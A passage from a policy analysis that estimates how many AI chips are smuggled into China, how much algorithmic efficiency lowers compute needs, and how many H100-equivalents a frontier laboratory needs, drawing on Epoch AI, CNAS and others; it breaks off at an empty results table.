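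Here is the same comparison for China at the end of 2025, using 1.1 million lawful H100e, a world stock of 20 million and Epoch AI's 90% range for smuggling:

| Smuggling estimate | Smuggled H100e | Share of China's total | China's share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 5.5% |
| Low | 290,000 | 21% | 7% |
| Median | 660,000 | 38% | 9% |
| High | 1,600,000 | 59% | 14% |

At the high estimate of smuggling, smuggled chips supply more of China's computing power than all lawful sources combined, but China still has less than a seventh of the world's total.

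Something similar seems likely for the chips that each country adds in 2026. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) quotes Georgia Adamson of IFP saying that the United States would add 31 times as much AI computing power as China that year if it banned all chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any. IFP assumes that smugglers will bring in 276,000 chips, or 4% of planned American production. In 2023, CNAS treated 4% as the best case for smugglers in 2025. If American users get between 70% and all of that planned production, and the smuggled chips are as fast as theirs, smuggling would more than double what China adds. The United States would then add 11 to 14 times as much computing power as China, instead of 31 times.

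### How much China would have without the controls

China's own total is the better comparison for the delay question because it shows how much computing power China would lose if enforcement stopped the smuggling. The world total shows how far behind China would still be if the smuggling continued. Answering the threshold question requires knowing how many chips China would own without controls, which neither total shows.

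China accounted for about 22% of Nvidia's revenue before the first controls in 2022, according to The Economist. That share is a rough guide to how much of the world's computing power China might have without controls. A 22% share would be 4.4 million H100e, 3.3 million more than China's lawful stock at the end of 2025. Smuggling had filled about a fifth of that gap by Epoch AI's median estimate and about half by its upper bound.

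But 22% may well be too high. American companies might have outspent Chinese ones after ChatGPT even without controls, and much of the world's computing power now comes from chips Google designed for itself. If China's share without controls were 15%, the shortage would be only 1.9 million H100e. Smuggling would then have filled about a third of it at the median estimate and more than four fifths at the upper bound. So the case that smuggling leaves the controls largely intact is fairly strong at the median, but at the upper bound it depends on how much China would have bought in an open market.

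### Grunewald's later position

In 2026 Grunewald wrote in *The Substrate*, an AI hardware newsletter he co-writes, that smuggling is a serious problem but does not make the controls ineffective overall. This may seem inconsistent with the threshold of 25,000 chips a year that he suggested in 2023. His and Fist's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled in 2024 was more than five times that threshold, and Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 was 280,000 chips, or eleven times the threshold.

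Industry growth explains only part of this. If the threshold had risen in step with world sales, it would have reached about 68,000 chips by 2025, which is still only about a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate.

The better explanation is that the two statements concern different things, since Grunewald and Aird set their threshold for one laboratory. Smuggling above that level can keep several Chinese laboratories training good models while the country remains far short of chips. Someone who cares about the national shortage can therefore accept that smuggling passed the 2023 threshold long ago and still think the controls are worth having.

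China's small share of the world total is less reassuring if a single well-supplied laboratory is enough for frontier AI development. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips for 2025 is 480,000 H100e, more than twice the 200,000 H100s that xAI had in Memphis that March. China's share would matter much less if Beijing could gather most of those chips in one place, but so far they seem to be scattered among many competing buyers.

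### Evidence that could change the answer

Few people now dispute that AI chips are smuggled. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that he believed smuggling happens, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. People disagree about how many chips are smuggled, and better data could change either side's conclusion.

Epoch AI's view would be wrong if smuggled chips added up to several million, and SemiAnalysis now claims something close to that. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that SemiAnalysis estimates more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China, and that the firm says the Commerce Department has come to a similar conclusion. SemiAnalysis did not publish the number of chips or the mix of models.

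If the 1.5 gigawatts is the power rating of the chips alone, it could mean 2.1 million H200s or 1.5 million B200s, which is between 2.1 and 3.75 million H100e. If it covers whole data centres, which according to Epoch AI draw about twice as much power as their chips, both figures halve. The full range is therefore about 1.1 to 3.75 million H100e. Even the low end is well above Epoch AI's median, although SemiAnalysis's count also includes most of 2026.

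The upper end would probably make smuggling China's largest source of computing power, and would be nearly as much as China needed to catch up with Google at the end of 2025. But the world's stock has grown too. If it grew about 2.5 times during 2026, in line with the recent growth in chip sales, 3.75 million H100e would still be less than a tenth of it. China's position might also weaken because Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* forecasts that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

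The CNAS conclusion would be doubtful if smuggling were near the bottom of its range. That looks unlikely, because 1% of training capacity in 2024 would mean only about 10,000 H100e, and Epoch AI's lower bound for that year is 64,000. More plausibly, smuggled chips could stop mattering if China had good substitutes, for instance because it imported H200s under licence in large numbers or its laboratories began training their best models on Huawei chips.

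Physical inspections could narrow the range a good deal. In 2023 CNAS proposed that BIS keep a registry of exported chips and ask the owners of a random sample to produce them. To have probability *p* of finding at least one missing chip when *N* out of *S* have disappeared, the number of inspections needed is:

inspections = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *N*/*S*)

If 10,000 of a million exported chips are missing, 229 inspections give a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 3% are missing, 76 inspections are enough. Measuring the missing share takes a larger sample, but about 1,100 inspections would estimate a share of 3% to within a percentage point, with 95% confidence. Not every missing chip would be in China, and owners might have innocent reasons for failing to produce one. Even so, a sample of that size would be better evidence of the scale of diversion than the press reports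 and indictments behind the current estimates.

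## The view that chip counts decide little

Setting any threshold for smuggling requires knowing roughly how many chips a given level of AI takes. That number falls every year because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Some analysts conclude that no chip count can determine how far a country's AI will advance.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from a London think tank, gives three reasons why chips are not a permanent chokepoint. Rising demand makes the controls hard to enforce. Developers can improve models with better algorithms and design as well as with more computing power. And countries benefit from AI by spreading it through their economies, where smaller models are often good enough. The paper argues only that chips matter less than they used to. It accepts that the controls limit Chinese computing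 power, and its suggested remedies include a limit on the computing used to train powerful AI.

Angela Zhang, a law professor, goes further and argues that the controls backfired by pushing Chinese companies to become efficient. CSIS replies that every leading developer, American or Chinese, was already trying to improve efficiency to save money, but grants that the controls steered DeepSeek towards techniques that suit the H800. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues only that even the best hardware controls can't completely stop progress.

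People in the industry have money at stake. When Jensen Huang says China already has enough computing power, he is also making a case for letting Nvidia sell there. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that his worries about the controls had eased, and Huawei sells the Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek is often cited as an example of doing more with less, but its founder, Liang Wenfeng, doesn't share the view that chip counts decide little. According to CSIS, he has said that the restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results.

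### How fast the requirement falls

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a developer gets from a given amount of training computation. If it triples, a model of the same quality takes a third of the computation to train. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that matching AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019, or about 1.7 times less each year.

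Estimates for language models are higher and much less certain. The older standard estimate, which Ho and others published in 2024, is a factor of about 3 a year. In 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed a factor of about 4 a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into one capability scale and got about 6 times a year. They assume that

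capability = *k* × ln(training FLOP) + *b*

where *k* is the benefit of extra computation and *b* the quality of the methods. Among the best models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. With *k* at 0.168, the yearly saving is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But they could measure *k* in only three families of models, all from Meta. One family implies a saving of 4 times a year and another implies 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

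*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates how quickly the computation needed to match earlier models falls. For each capability level, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with the least computation so far. The median line shows a 16-fold reduction a year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter warns that such lines often rest on a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the computation. If that monthly rate continued for a year, the reduction would be 244 million-fold. The newsletter's best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

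To see what these rates mean for chips, take the 25,000 A100s that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4, or about 7,900 H100e. If the length of the run stays the same, the number needed to match GPT-4 falls as follows:

| Years later | 3 times a year | 6 times | 16 times | 60 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,600 | 1,300 | 490 | 130 |
| 2 | 880 | 220 | 31 | 2 |
| 3 | 290 | 37 | 2 | less than 1 |

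Even at the slowest rate, one smuggling network with about 2,300 H100s to sell could supply the whole run after little more than a year. The last column is hard to believe beyond the first year. Epoch AI's newsletter raises a similar doubt about its own figure of 10 times a year, which would imply a millionfold gain in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two designs don't differ nearly that much, and the newsletter suggests that better training data accounts for much of the gain.

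### What DeepSeek-V3 took to train

DeepSeek-V3 is the usual evidence that a few chips are enough. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800 chips. The main run processed 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 chip-hours and the final tuning took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the total cost is $5.576 million.

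These figures are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to predict that a model of V3's size would take about 2.5 million chip-hours to train. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on better chips and performed no better than V3. This elevenfold difference shouldn't be read as a yearly rate of progress, because the two models have different designs. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) for every token, while V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion.

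According to DeepSeek's report, the $5.576 million excludes earlier research and experiments on the design and data. It also treats the chips as rented by the hour. CSIS cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek and its parent company had spent $1.63 billion on servers, almost 300 times as much. So 2,048 chips were enough for the final run once the team knew what to build, but the team probably had several times as many to work that out.

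### What later Chinese models disclose

DeepSeek put V3's chip-hours in the abstract of its report. The abstract of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the size of the models and the amount of data, but no chip-hours or cost. A common rule of thumb still gives a rough figure for the main run, because training takes about six operations per active parameter per token:

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Approximate FLOP |
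|---|---|---|---|
| V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Flash (April 2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Pro (April 2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

V4-Flash took about a quarter less computation to train than V3. Yet in DeepSeek's own tests, its base version beats that of V3.2, a later model in the V3 line, on most benchmarks, which shows the computation needed for a given level of performance falling. But for V4-Pro, its best model, DeepSeek combined better methods with about three times V3's computation. V4-Pro's main training run would have taken about 160 days on the V3 cluster at the same speed.

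Other disclosed training runs are small too. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2,016 H800s for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5. For MiniMax-M1 it lists 512 H800s over three weeks, costing $0.53 million, but these figures cover only reinforcement learning, a late stage in which the model practises tasks and gets feedback.

Reports disagree on which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Fortune (2026) and Tom's Hardware wrote that it used Huawei's Ascend chips. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* says that DeepSeek used Nvidia chips, and the traces of Blackwell in the weights support this. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of the V4 models on an Ascend system, so Huawei's hardware can handle at least some of the later stages of training.

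ChinaTalk's account of DeepSeek's V4 counts against the view that chips matter little. ChinaTalk cites Chinese reporting that the attempt to move training from Nvidia to Huawei chips helped delay the model, and that a training run failed badly in mid-2025. DeepSeek also put off work on generating images, mainly because it was short of computing power and cash. When it launched V4-Pro, it said that a shortage of high-end chips was limiting the service.

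### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, and can greatly reduce the computation needed for training. Epoch AI's newsletter gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training computation. The reduction is partly due to how computation is counted, since the student's total leaves out the teacher's training. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate for this reason.

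DeepSeek openly distils its own models. It used an R1 model to improve V3's reasoning. To build V4, it trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into one model.

Whether DeepSeek also distilled American models is contested. In January 2025 OpenAI said it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek may have done so. CSIS considers the evidence quite strong, because early DeepSeek models often answered "I'm ChatGPT" when asked what they were. Models could also learn that answer by accident, since developers collect training data from the web, which contains a lot of ChatGPT's text. Tom's Hardware reported that American accusations of AI theft were escalating when V4 came out.

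If Chinese laboratories do distil American models, they are making up for missing chips with computation that American companies have already paid for. CSIS compares the worst case to a drug industry without patents, where inventing a product costs billions and copying it costs very little. But distillation trains on another model's outputs, so it helps a laboratory reach a level of capability that someone else has already reached. Epoch AI's newsletter notes that it doesn't make higher levels attainable with the same computation.

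### Leaders get the savings too

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that every developer can reach a higher level with the computing power it already has.

Suppose one laboratory has 100,000 chips, another has 10,000, and a model takes 50,000 chips to train in three months. Only the larger laboratory can build it this year. If training methods become six times as efficient by next year, the model will take about 8,300 chips, and the smaller laboratory can build it too. But by then the larger laboratory can train a model that would have taken 600,000 chips with the old methods. The smaller one can train a model that would have taken 60,000, so it is still behind by a factor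 of ten.

The main reply to Chatham House is that greater efficiency makes it cheaper to follow the leading developers, but those developers usually spend what they save on a better model. Pilz and colleagues allow an exception for tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger computer now gives little advantage there.

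The example assumes both laboratories get the new methods at the same time. DeepSeek publishes nearly all of its methods, and by early 2025 American companies were adapting techniques from V3 and R1. American laboratories publish less, and CSIS says they had already discovered some of DeepSeek's techniques but kept them secret, so DeepSeek had to discover them independently.

Methods don't seem to stay secret for long, though. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 without explaining how to build it, and DeepSeek released R1 about four months later. DeepSeek estimates that V4 trails the best models by 3 to 6 months in reasoning, although ChinaTalk says the gap feels longer. If leaders' methods reach followers after six months and efficiency improves sixfold a year, a follower needs about 2.4 times as many chips as a leader for the same result, or about 1.7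 times as many if efficiency improves threefold. The delay adds to the leader's advantage, but much less than a tenfold difference in chips does.

The same improvement in method may also save more computation in larger training runs. Epoch AI's newsletter describes experiments in which switching from an older design to the transformer, the basis of today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 6.3 in a very small run and 26 in a run 30 times larger. If this pattern holds for frontier models, efficiency gains favour whoever has the most chips. The experiments were many thousands of times smaller than a frontier run, so the evidence is only suggestive. Chips also help laboratories find new methods, because many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones.

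The best recent evidence for Chatham House's view is that models improved in the year before the newsletter appeared, though training computation did not grow much. The newsletter attributes this improvement to better data, which depends less on the size of the training cluster. But IFP points out that laboratories now use chips to generate training data and to let models practise, so better data also requires computing power.

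### Which thresholds shrink and which grow

For a fixed capability, such as matching GPT-4 or finding a particular kind of software flaw, the number of chips needed falls by a factor of perhaps 3 to 10 every year. Chatham House is right about such goals. Controls can only delay China from gaining a specific capability, and after a few years even a small amount of smuggling would supply enough chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about monitoring, that inspectors who want to detect training to a set capability have to watch a growing share of the world's computing power.

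The number of chips needed to keep pace with the leaders grows, because the leaders keep enlarging their training runs and efficiency gains that everyone shares cancel out. If efficiency improves 6 times a year, a laboratory that only wants to match last year's best model needs a sixth of the chips that model took. But next year it has to match a larger run, so its needs grow as fast as the leaders' do.

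The number of chips needed to serve users probably grows too, even though each answer takes less computation. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs only 27% as much computation per token as V3.2. CSIS expects such savings to increase total demand for chips, because people use more AI when it costs less.

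## How many chips a frontier laboratory needs

Keeping pace with the leading laboratories takes more computing power every year. The training runs for GPT-4 and Grok 4 give a starting point for estimating how much. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the first smuggling threshold was based on the size of the cluster used to train it. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and Epoch AI still listed its training run as the largest known in September 2026.

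### From FLOP to chips

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, gives the length of the run as 90 to 100 days. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If the run lasted 95 days at 34% utilisation, the number of chips was:

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (312 × 10¹² × 0.34 × 8.2 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 23,000 A100s

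That is about 7,200 H100e, close to the computing power of the 25,000 A100s that OpenAI reportedly used. The match is not independent evidence for either number, because Epoch AI calculated GPT-4's FLOP from the hardware and the length of the run.

Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 25 times as much. An H100 is rated at 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. For a 90-day run at 35% utilisation:

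5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.35 × 7.78 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 186,000 H100s

This would have occupied nearly all of the 200,000 H100s that xAI had in Memphis. Epoch AI's lower estimate is 246 million H100-hours, or about 114,000 chips running for 90 days. Finishing the run in that many hours would have required about 57% utilisation, above the 30% to 50% that Epoch AI gives as typical for large runs. xAI may have done some of the training in an 8-bit format, in which the H100 is twice as fast. One of the estimates may also be wrong, since both rest largely on public statements from xAI that Epoch AI calls vague.

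The number of chips for a run of Grok 4's size depends on utilisation and even more on how long the laboratory is willing to wait:

| Length of run | 30% utilisation | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 325,000 | 244,000 | 195,000 |
| 90 days | 217,000 | 163,000 | 130,000 |
| 180 days | 108,000 | 81,000 | 65,000 |
| 365 days | 53,000 | 40,000 | 32,000 |

A laboratory with 40,000 H100s could therefore have matched the computation used to train Grok 4, but its model would have come out nine months later than one from a 90-day run. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* treats a year as the practical maximum for a training run.

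For most other American models, even the size of the training run is a guess. In its list of large models, Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and marks the figure as low-precision. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumes that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 35% utilisation, that comes to 1.1 × 10²⁶ to 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so even the low end is well above the listed figure. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often infers the computation from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose computation is known, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A chip count calculated from such an estimate would be off by the same factor.

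No public estimate seems to exist for the closed frontier models of 2026, whose weights their developers keep private. Epoch AI's Josh You wrote in May 2026 that data on such models had been limited since early 2025. Grok 4 may hold the record only because developers have kept later and larger training runs secret.

### The final run is a small part of the work

The calculations above cover only the final run, which produces the model the laboratory releases. Before that run, the laboratory runs experiments at several scales, generates training data with existing models and trains versions it never releases, and some of these jobs fail.

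Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies. In each case, they divided the estimated cost of the final runs by everything the company spent on computing for research and development (R&D):

| Company | R&D computing, about one year | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
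| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

OpenAI also spent about $1.8 billion in 2024 running its models for users, so final training runs were only about 7% of its total computing bill.

The $5 billion total for OpenAI's R&D computing is partly a guess. Press reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research computing, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research. If OpenAI spread the cost over four years, the R&D total would be $7 billion and the share for final runs would fall to about 7%. The reports also relied on projections for the last quarter of the year.

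The figures for Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and MiniMax are firmer because the two Chinese companies disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. But Denain and Wu still had to estimate how much went to final training runs. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of their estimate for MiniMax. Without the Hailuo models, final runs would make up 12.2% of MiniMax's spending, although that is a lower bound because the total still includes the research behind those models.

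These are shares of spending, not of operations performed. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because chips used for experiments are idle more of the time. But spending is the better guide to how many chips a laboratory needs, because it needs a chip for the whole experiment even if the chip is idle half the time.

Reinforcement learning has increased the number of chips needed for a given amount of training, because the model must write out answers to many problems, which uses chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for ordinary training on H800s and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, though their appendix uses a lower range of 1% to 10%. If half of a run the size of Grok 4's were reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation and the other half were ordinary training at 35%, the laboratory would need about 418,000 H100s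 to finish in 90 days. It would need about 186,000 if the whole run were ordinary training at 35%.

### Serving users

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its computing power about equally between R&D and inference in 2025, and had around a billion users. Half of its computing power at the end of that year was about 870,000 H100e, or one H100e for every 1,150 users. A laboratory with 100 million users who used its models as heavily would need about 87,000 H100e for inference alone.

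That excludes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), including them would raise OpenAI's total by up to 25%.

Laboratories could shift computing power back towards research. AI 2027's older *Compute Forecast* predicts that the leading company in 2027 will use 35% of its computing power for experiments, 20% for generating training data, and about 20% each for training runs and outside customers. A laboratory in a country short of chips could also choose to serve few users, as long as someone other than its users pays for its research.

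### Can a follower manage with less?

A laboratory some way behind the frontier should be able to skip many experiments. It can read what the leaders publish, train on the outputs of their models, or learn from a rival's release that something is possible. If so, final training runs should take up a larger share of its R&D than at OpenAI. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

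Followers' budgets are much smaller. At $2 per chip-hour, MiniMax's $141 million would keep about 8,000 H800s running all year, and Z.ai's $216 million would pay for about 12,000. Denain and Wu consider prices from $1.50 to $3 plausible, which would mean anywhere from a third more chips to a third fewer. Z.ai's figure leaves out research on hardware the company owns, so its true total is somewhat higher.

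So both companies could have done their R&D in 2024 and 2025 with well under 25,000 H100e. Neither was at the frontier, but they made good models a little behind it and spent far less than OpenAI.

### What the leading laboratories have

In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of how much computing power individual laboratories use, building on rougher ones in You's newsletter article that May. The September figures include chips the laboratories rent and leave out those their parent companies use for other things:

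| Laboratory | H100e at the end of 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Together the five had about 6.1 million H100e, roughly nine times Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by then. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has no matching figure for Chinese laboratories because it covers only American ones so far.

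The OpenAI estimate is the best supported. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts power into chips by allowing about 1,450 watts for each H100, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. A GB200 takes about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s. At these rates, 1.9 gigawatts would power 1.3 million H100e if all the chips were H100s, or 2.3 million if they were all GB200s. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's mix of chips follows Nvidia's sales, which puts the total between those figures. As a check, it converted OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion in cloud spending for 2025 into chips and got 1.64 million H100e.

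The evidence for Anthropic is less direct. The 1.4-gigawatt figure comes from a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, described Anthropic's capacity to OpenAI's investors. That would be about three quarters of OpenAI's power, although Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on computing that year. Epoch AI suggests several explanations, including that Anthropic uses cheaper chips from Amazon and Google and that much of its growth came late in the year. An Amazon site in Indiana also supports a high total. It alone had about 470,000 H100e in use, presumably all or mostly by Anthropic.

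Estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta depend mainly on how their parent companies divide up their chips. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind gets about 46% of Google's working chips, with a range of 32% to 67%.

All the laboratories with earlier estimates had grown rapidly. OpenAI's stock rose from 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later, and by the end of 2025 it was about 17 times its 2023 level. During 2025, Anthropic went from 209,000 to 1.19 million and DeepMind from 420,000 to 1.58 million.

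### The largest sites

A single site can now hold as much computing power as a whole laboratory had in 2025. Epoch AI names Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Tennessee, as the largest in the world, and in September 2026 put its power capacity at about 946 megawatts. Assuming the chips are GB200s, the site had about 1.15 million H100e if that figure covers only computing equipment, or about 950,000 if a sixth of the power went to cooling and other overheads.

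By early November, Epoch AI put the largest known data centre at 1.5 million H100e. The site is presumably Colossus 2 after further expansion, since SpaceXAI was aiming for around 1.4 million H100e there. It could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 11 days at 35% utilisation.

Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta was the largest when Lee wrote in December 2025. In a month, it could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's, which is about as much computation as Grok 4's training used. Lee expected another Microsoft site, in Wisconsin, to do more than 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027.

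A laboratory in the United States can rent such a site instead of building one. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's older data centre, which has about 300,000 H100e. That contract added more H100e than Anthropic had in total at the end of 2024.

### How fast the need grows

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% range of 4 to 6. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives a similar rate for notable AI models of all kinds, a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010.

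Some of this growth comes from longer training runs, which Epoch AI finds have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. The other 3.6-fold increase has to come from more chips, faster chips or more efficient use of the same chips. On current trends, runs would reach the practical limit of one year in length around 2029, with a range of 2026 to 2036. After that, a laboratory could keep up the same growth only by adding chips faster.

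If the largest training run had kept growing fivefold each year after Grok 4, it would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in July 2026 and would reach 1.25 × 10²⁸ a year later. On the same assumptions as before, the 2026 run would occupy about 930,000 H100e for 90 days and the 2027 run 4.6 million. Colossus 2 is probably large enough for the 2026 run, but there is no public evidence that anyone has done a run of that size.

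Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) casts doubt on the trend by arguing that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5. Until then, most language models had used about 100 times as much computation for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, as for all later stages. The methods behind reasoning models, which appeared around September 2024, made those later stages far more productive. In Epoch AI's rough example, a company that might have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later stages could get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and no extra spending on later stages.

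OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, the training data and the computing power for the necessary experiments, and was under pressure from competitors.

The saving is probably temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that laboratories could increase the computation in the later stages tenfold every four months. At that rate, stages that started at 1% of pre-training computation would match it in eight months, and further growth would then noticeably increase the run's total computation. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more computation than GPT-4.5. No published figure shows whether it did.

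Grok 4 was also unusual for its time. According to Epoch AI, most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times as much computation as GPT-4. A run three times the size of GPT-4's, about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, takes around 22,000 H100s for 90 days. So until late 2025, 25,000 H100s would have been enough for the final run of a typical leading model, though not for the research behind it.

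OpenAI's R&D spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to around $8 billion in 2025, even as its final training runs shrank. For estimating chip needs, this spending matters more than the size of any one run. OpenAI's total stock of chips more than quadrupled in the year it released a model with a smaller final run.

Growth of about 4 times a year can't continue for long either. You points out that OpenAI has been growing faster than the world's supply of chips, which roughly tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's computing power and kept growing at these relative rates, they would have about 80% within five years. They could then grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips. This limit is unlikely to matter much before 2028.

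### How much the ageing of chips adds

Each year, a laboratory needs enough chips to expand its stock and replace those that wear out. When the stock grows fast, replacements are a small share of purchases, because the chips wearing out date from when the laboratory bought far fewer. If purchases grow by a factor *g* each year and chips last *L* years, that share is 1/*g*ᴸ. If purchases grow by a factor of 2.5 each year, replacements make up 2.6% of purchases when chips last four years, and 6.4% if poor maintenance means smuggled chips last only three.

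A laboratory that has stopped growing buys chips only to replace old ones. If chips last four years, it has to replace a quarter of its stock every year. Ageing matters little for a laboratory keeping pace with the leaders, but replacing old chips would eventually become the main cost for one that only wants to maintain a fixed capacity.

### One laboratory's need in 2026 and 2027

The split between final runs and other work makes it possible to estimate a laboratory's whole stock from its training runs:

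stock = FLOP of a year's final runs ÷ (FLOP per chip per year × final runs' share of R&D × R&D's share of all chips)

At 35% utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.09 × 10²² FLOP in a year, so Grok 4's final run would take about 46,000 H100s a full year. If final runs are 15% of R&D compute, the average of the three companies above, all R&D takes about 305,000 H100s. If the laboratory uses the same number again to serve users, it needs about 611,000. The length of the run doesn't appear in the formula because the chips go back to other work when the run ends.

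SpaceXAI had almost exactly this many at the end of 2025. The close match must be partly luck, because nobody outside the company knows how it divides its chips. With Epoch AI's lower figure of 246 million H100-hours for Grok 4, the result would be about 374,000.

The number of chips a laboratory needs also depends on its goal. In the low case below, it follows the leaders closely, learns a lot from them and serves few users. In the central case, it keeps up with the smallest of the five American laboratories, and in the high case, it keeps up with OpenAI.

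| Assumption | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final runs in 2025, in FLOP | 6 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ | – |
| Final runs' share of R&D | 20% | 15% | – |
| R&D's share of all chips | 75% | 50% | – |
| Stock at the end of 2025, in H100e | 37,000 | 611,000 | 1.74 million |
| Growth during 2026 | 2.5 times | 2.5 times | 4 times |
| Growth during 2027 | 2.5 times | 2.5 times | 3 times |

The low case starts from a training run about three times the size of GPT-4's, which was the upper end for most of the best models before late 2025. Its 20% share for final runs is close to MiniMax's, and its 75% share for R&D is an assumption. In both the low and central cases, the stock grows at the same rate as the computing power of new chips sold worldwide, half the 5-fold trend in training.

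The high case starts from Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI. According to forecasts cited by You, OpenAI will have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which with newer chips means about 4 times as much computing power. For 2027, OpenAI expects a capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. If it reached 12 gigawatts, as in You's example, its electrical capacity would grow about 2.2 times, and its computing power would grow about 3 times with continued improvements in the chips.

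Ignoring the small number of replacements, the results are:

| Result | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
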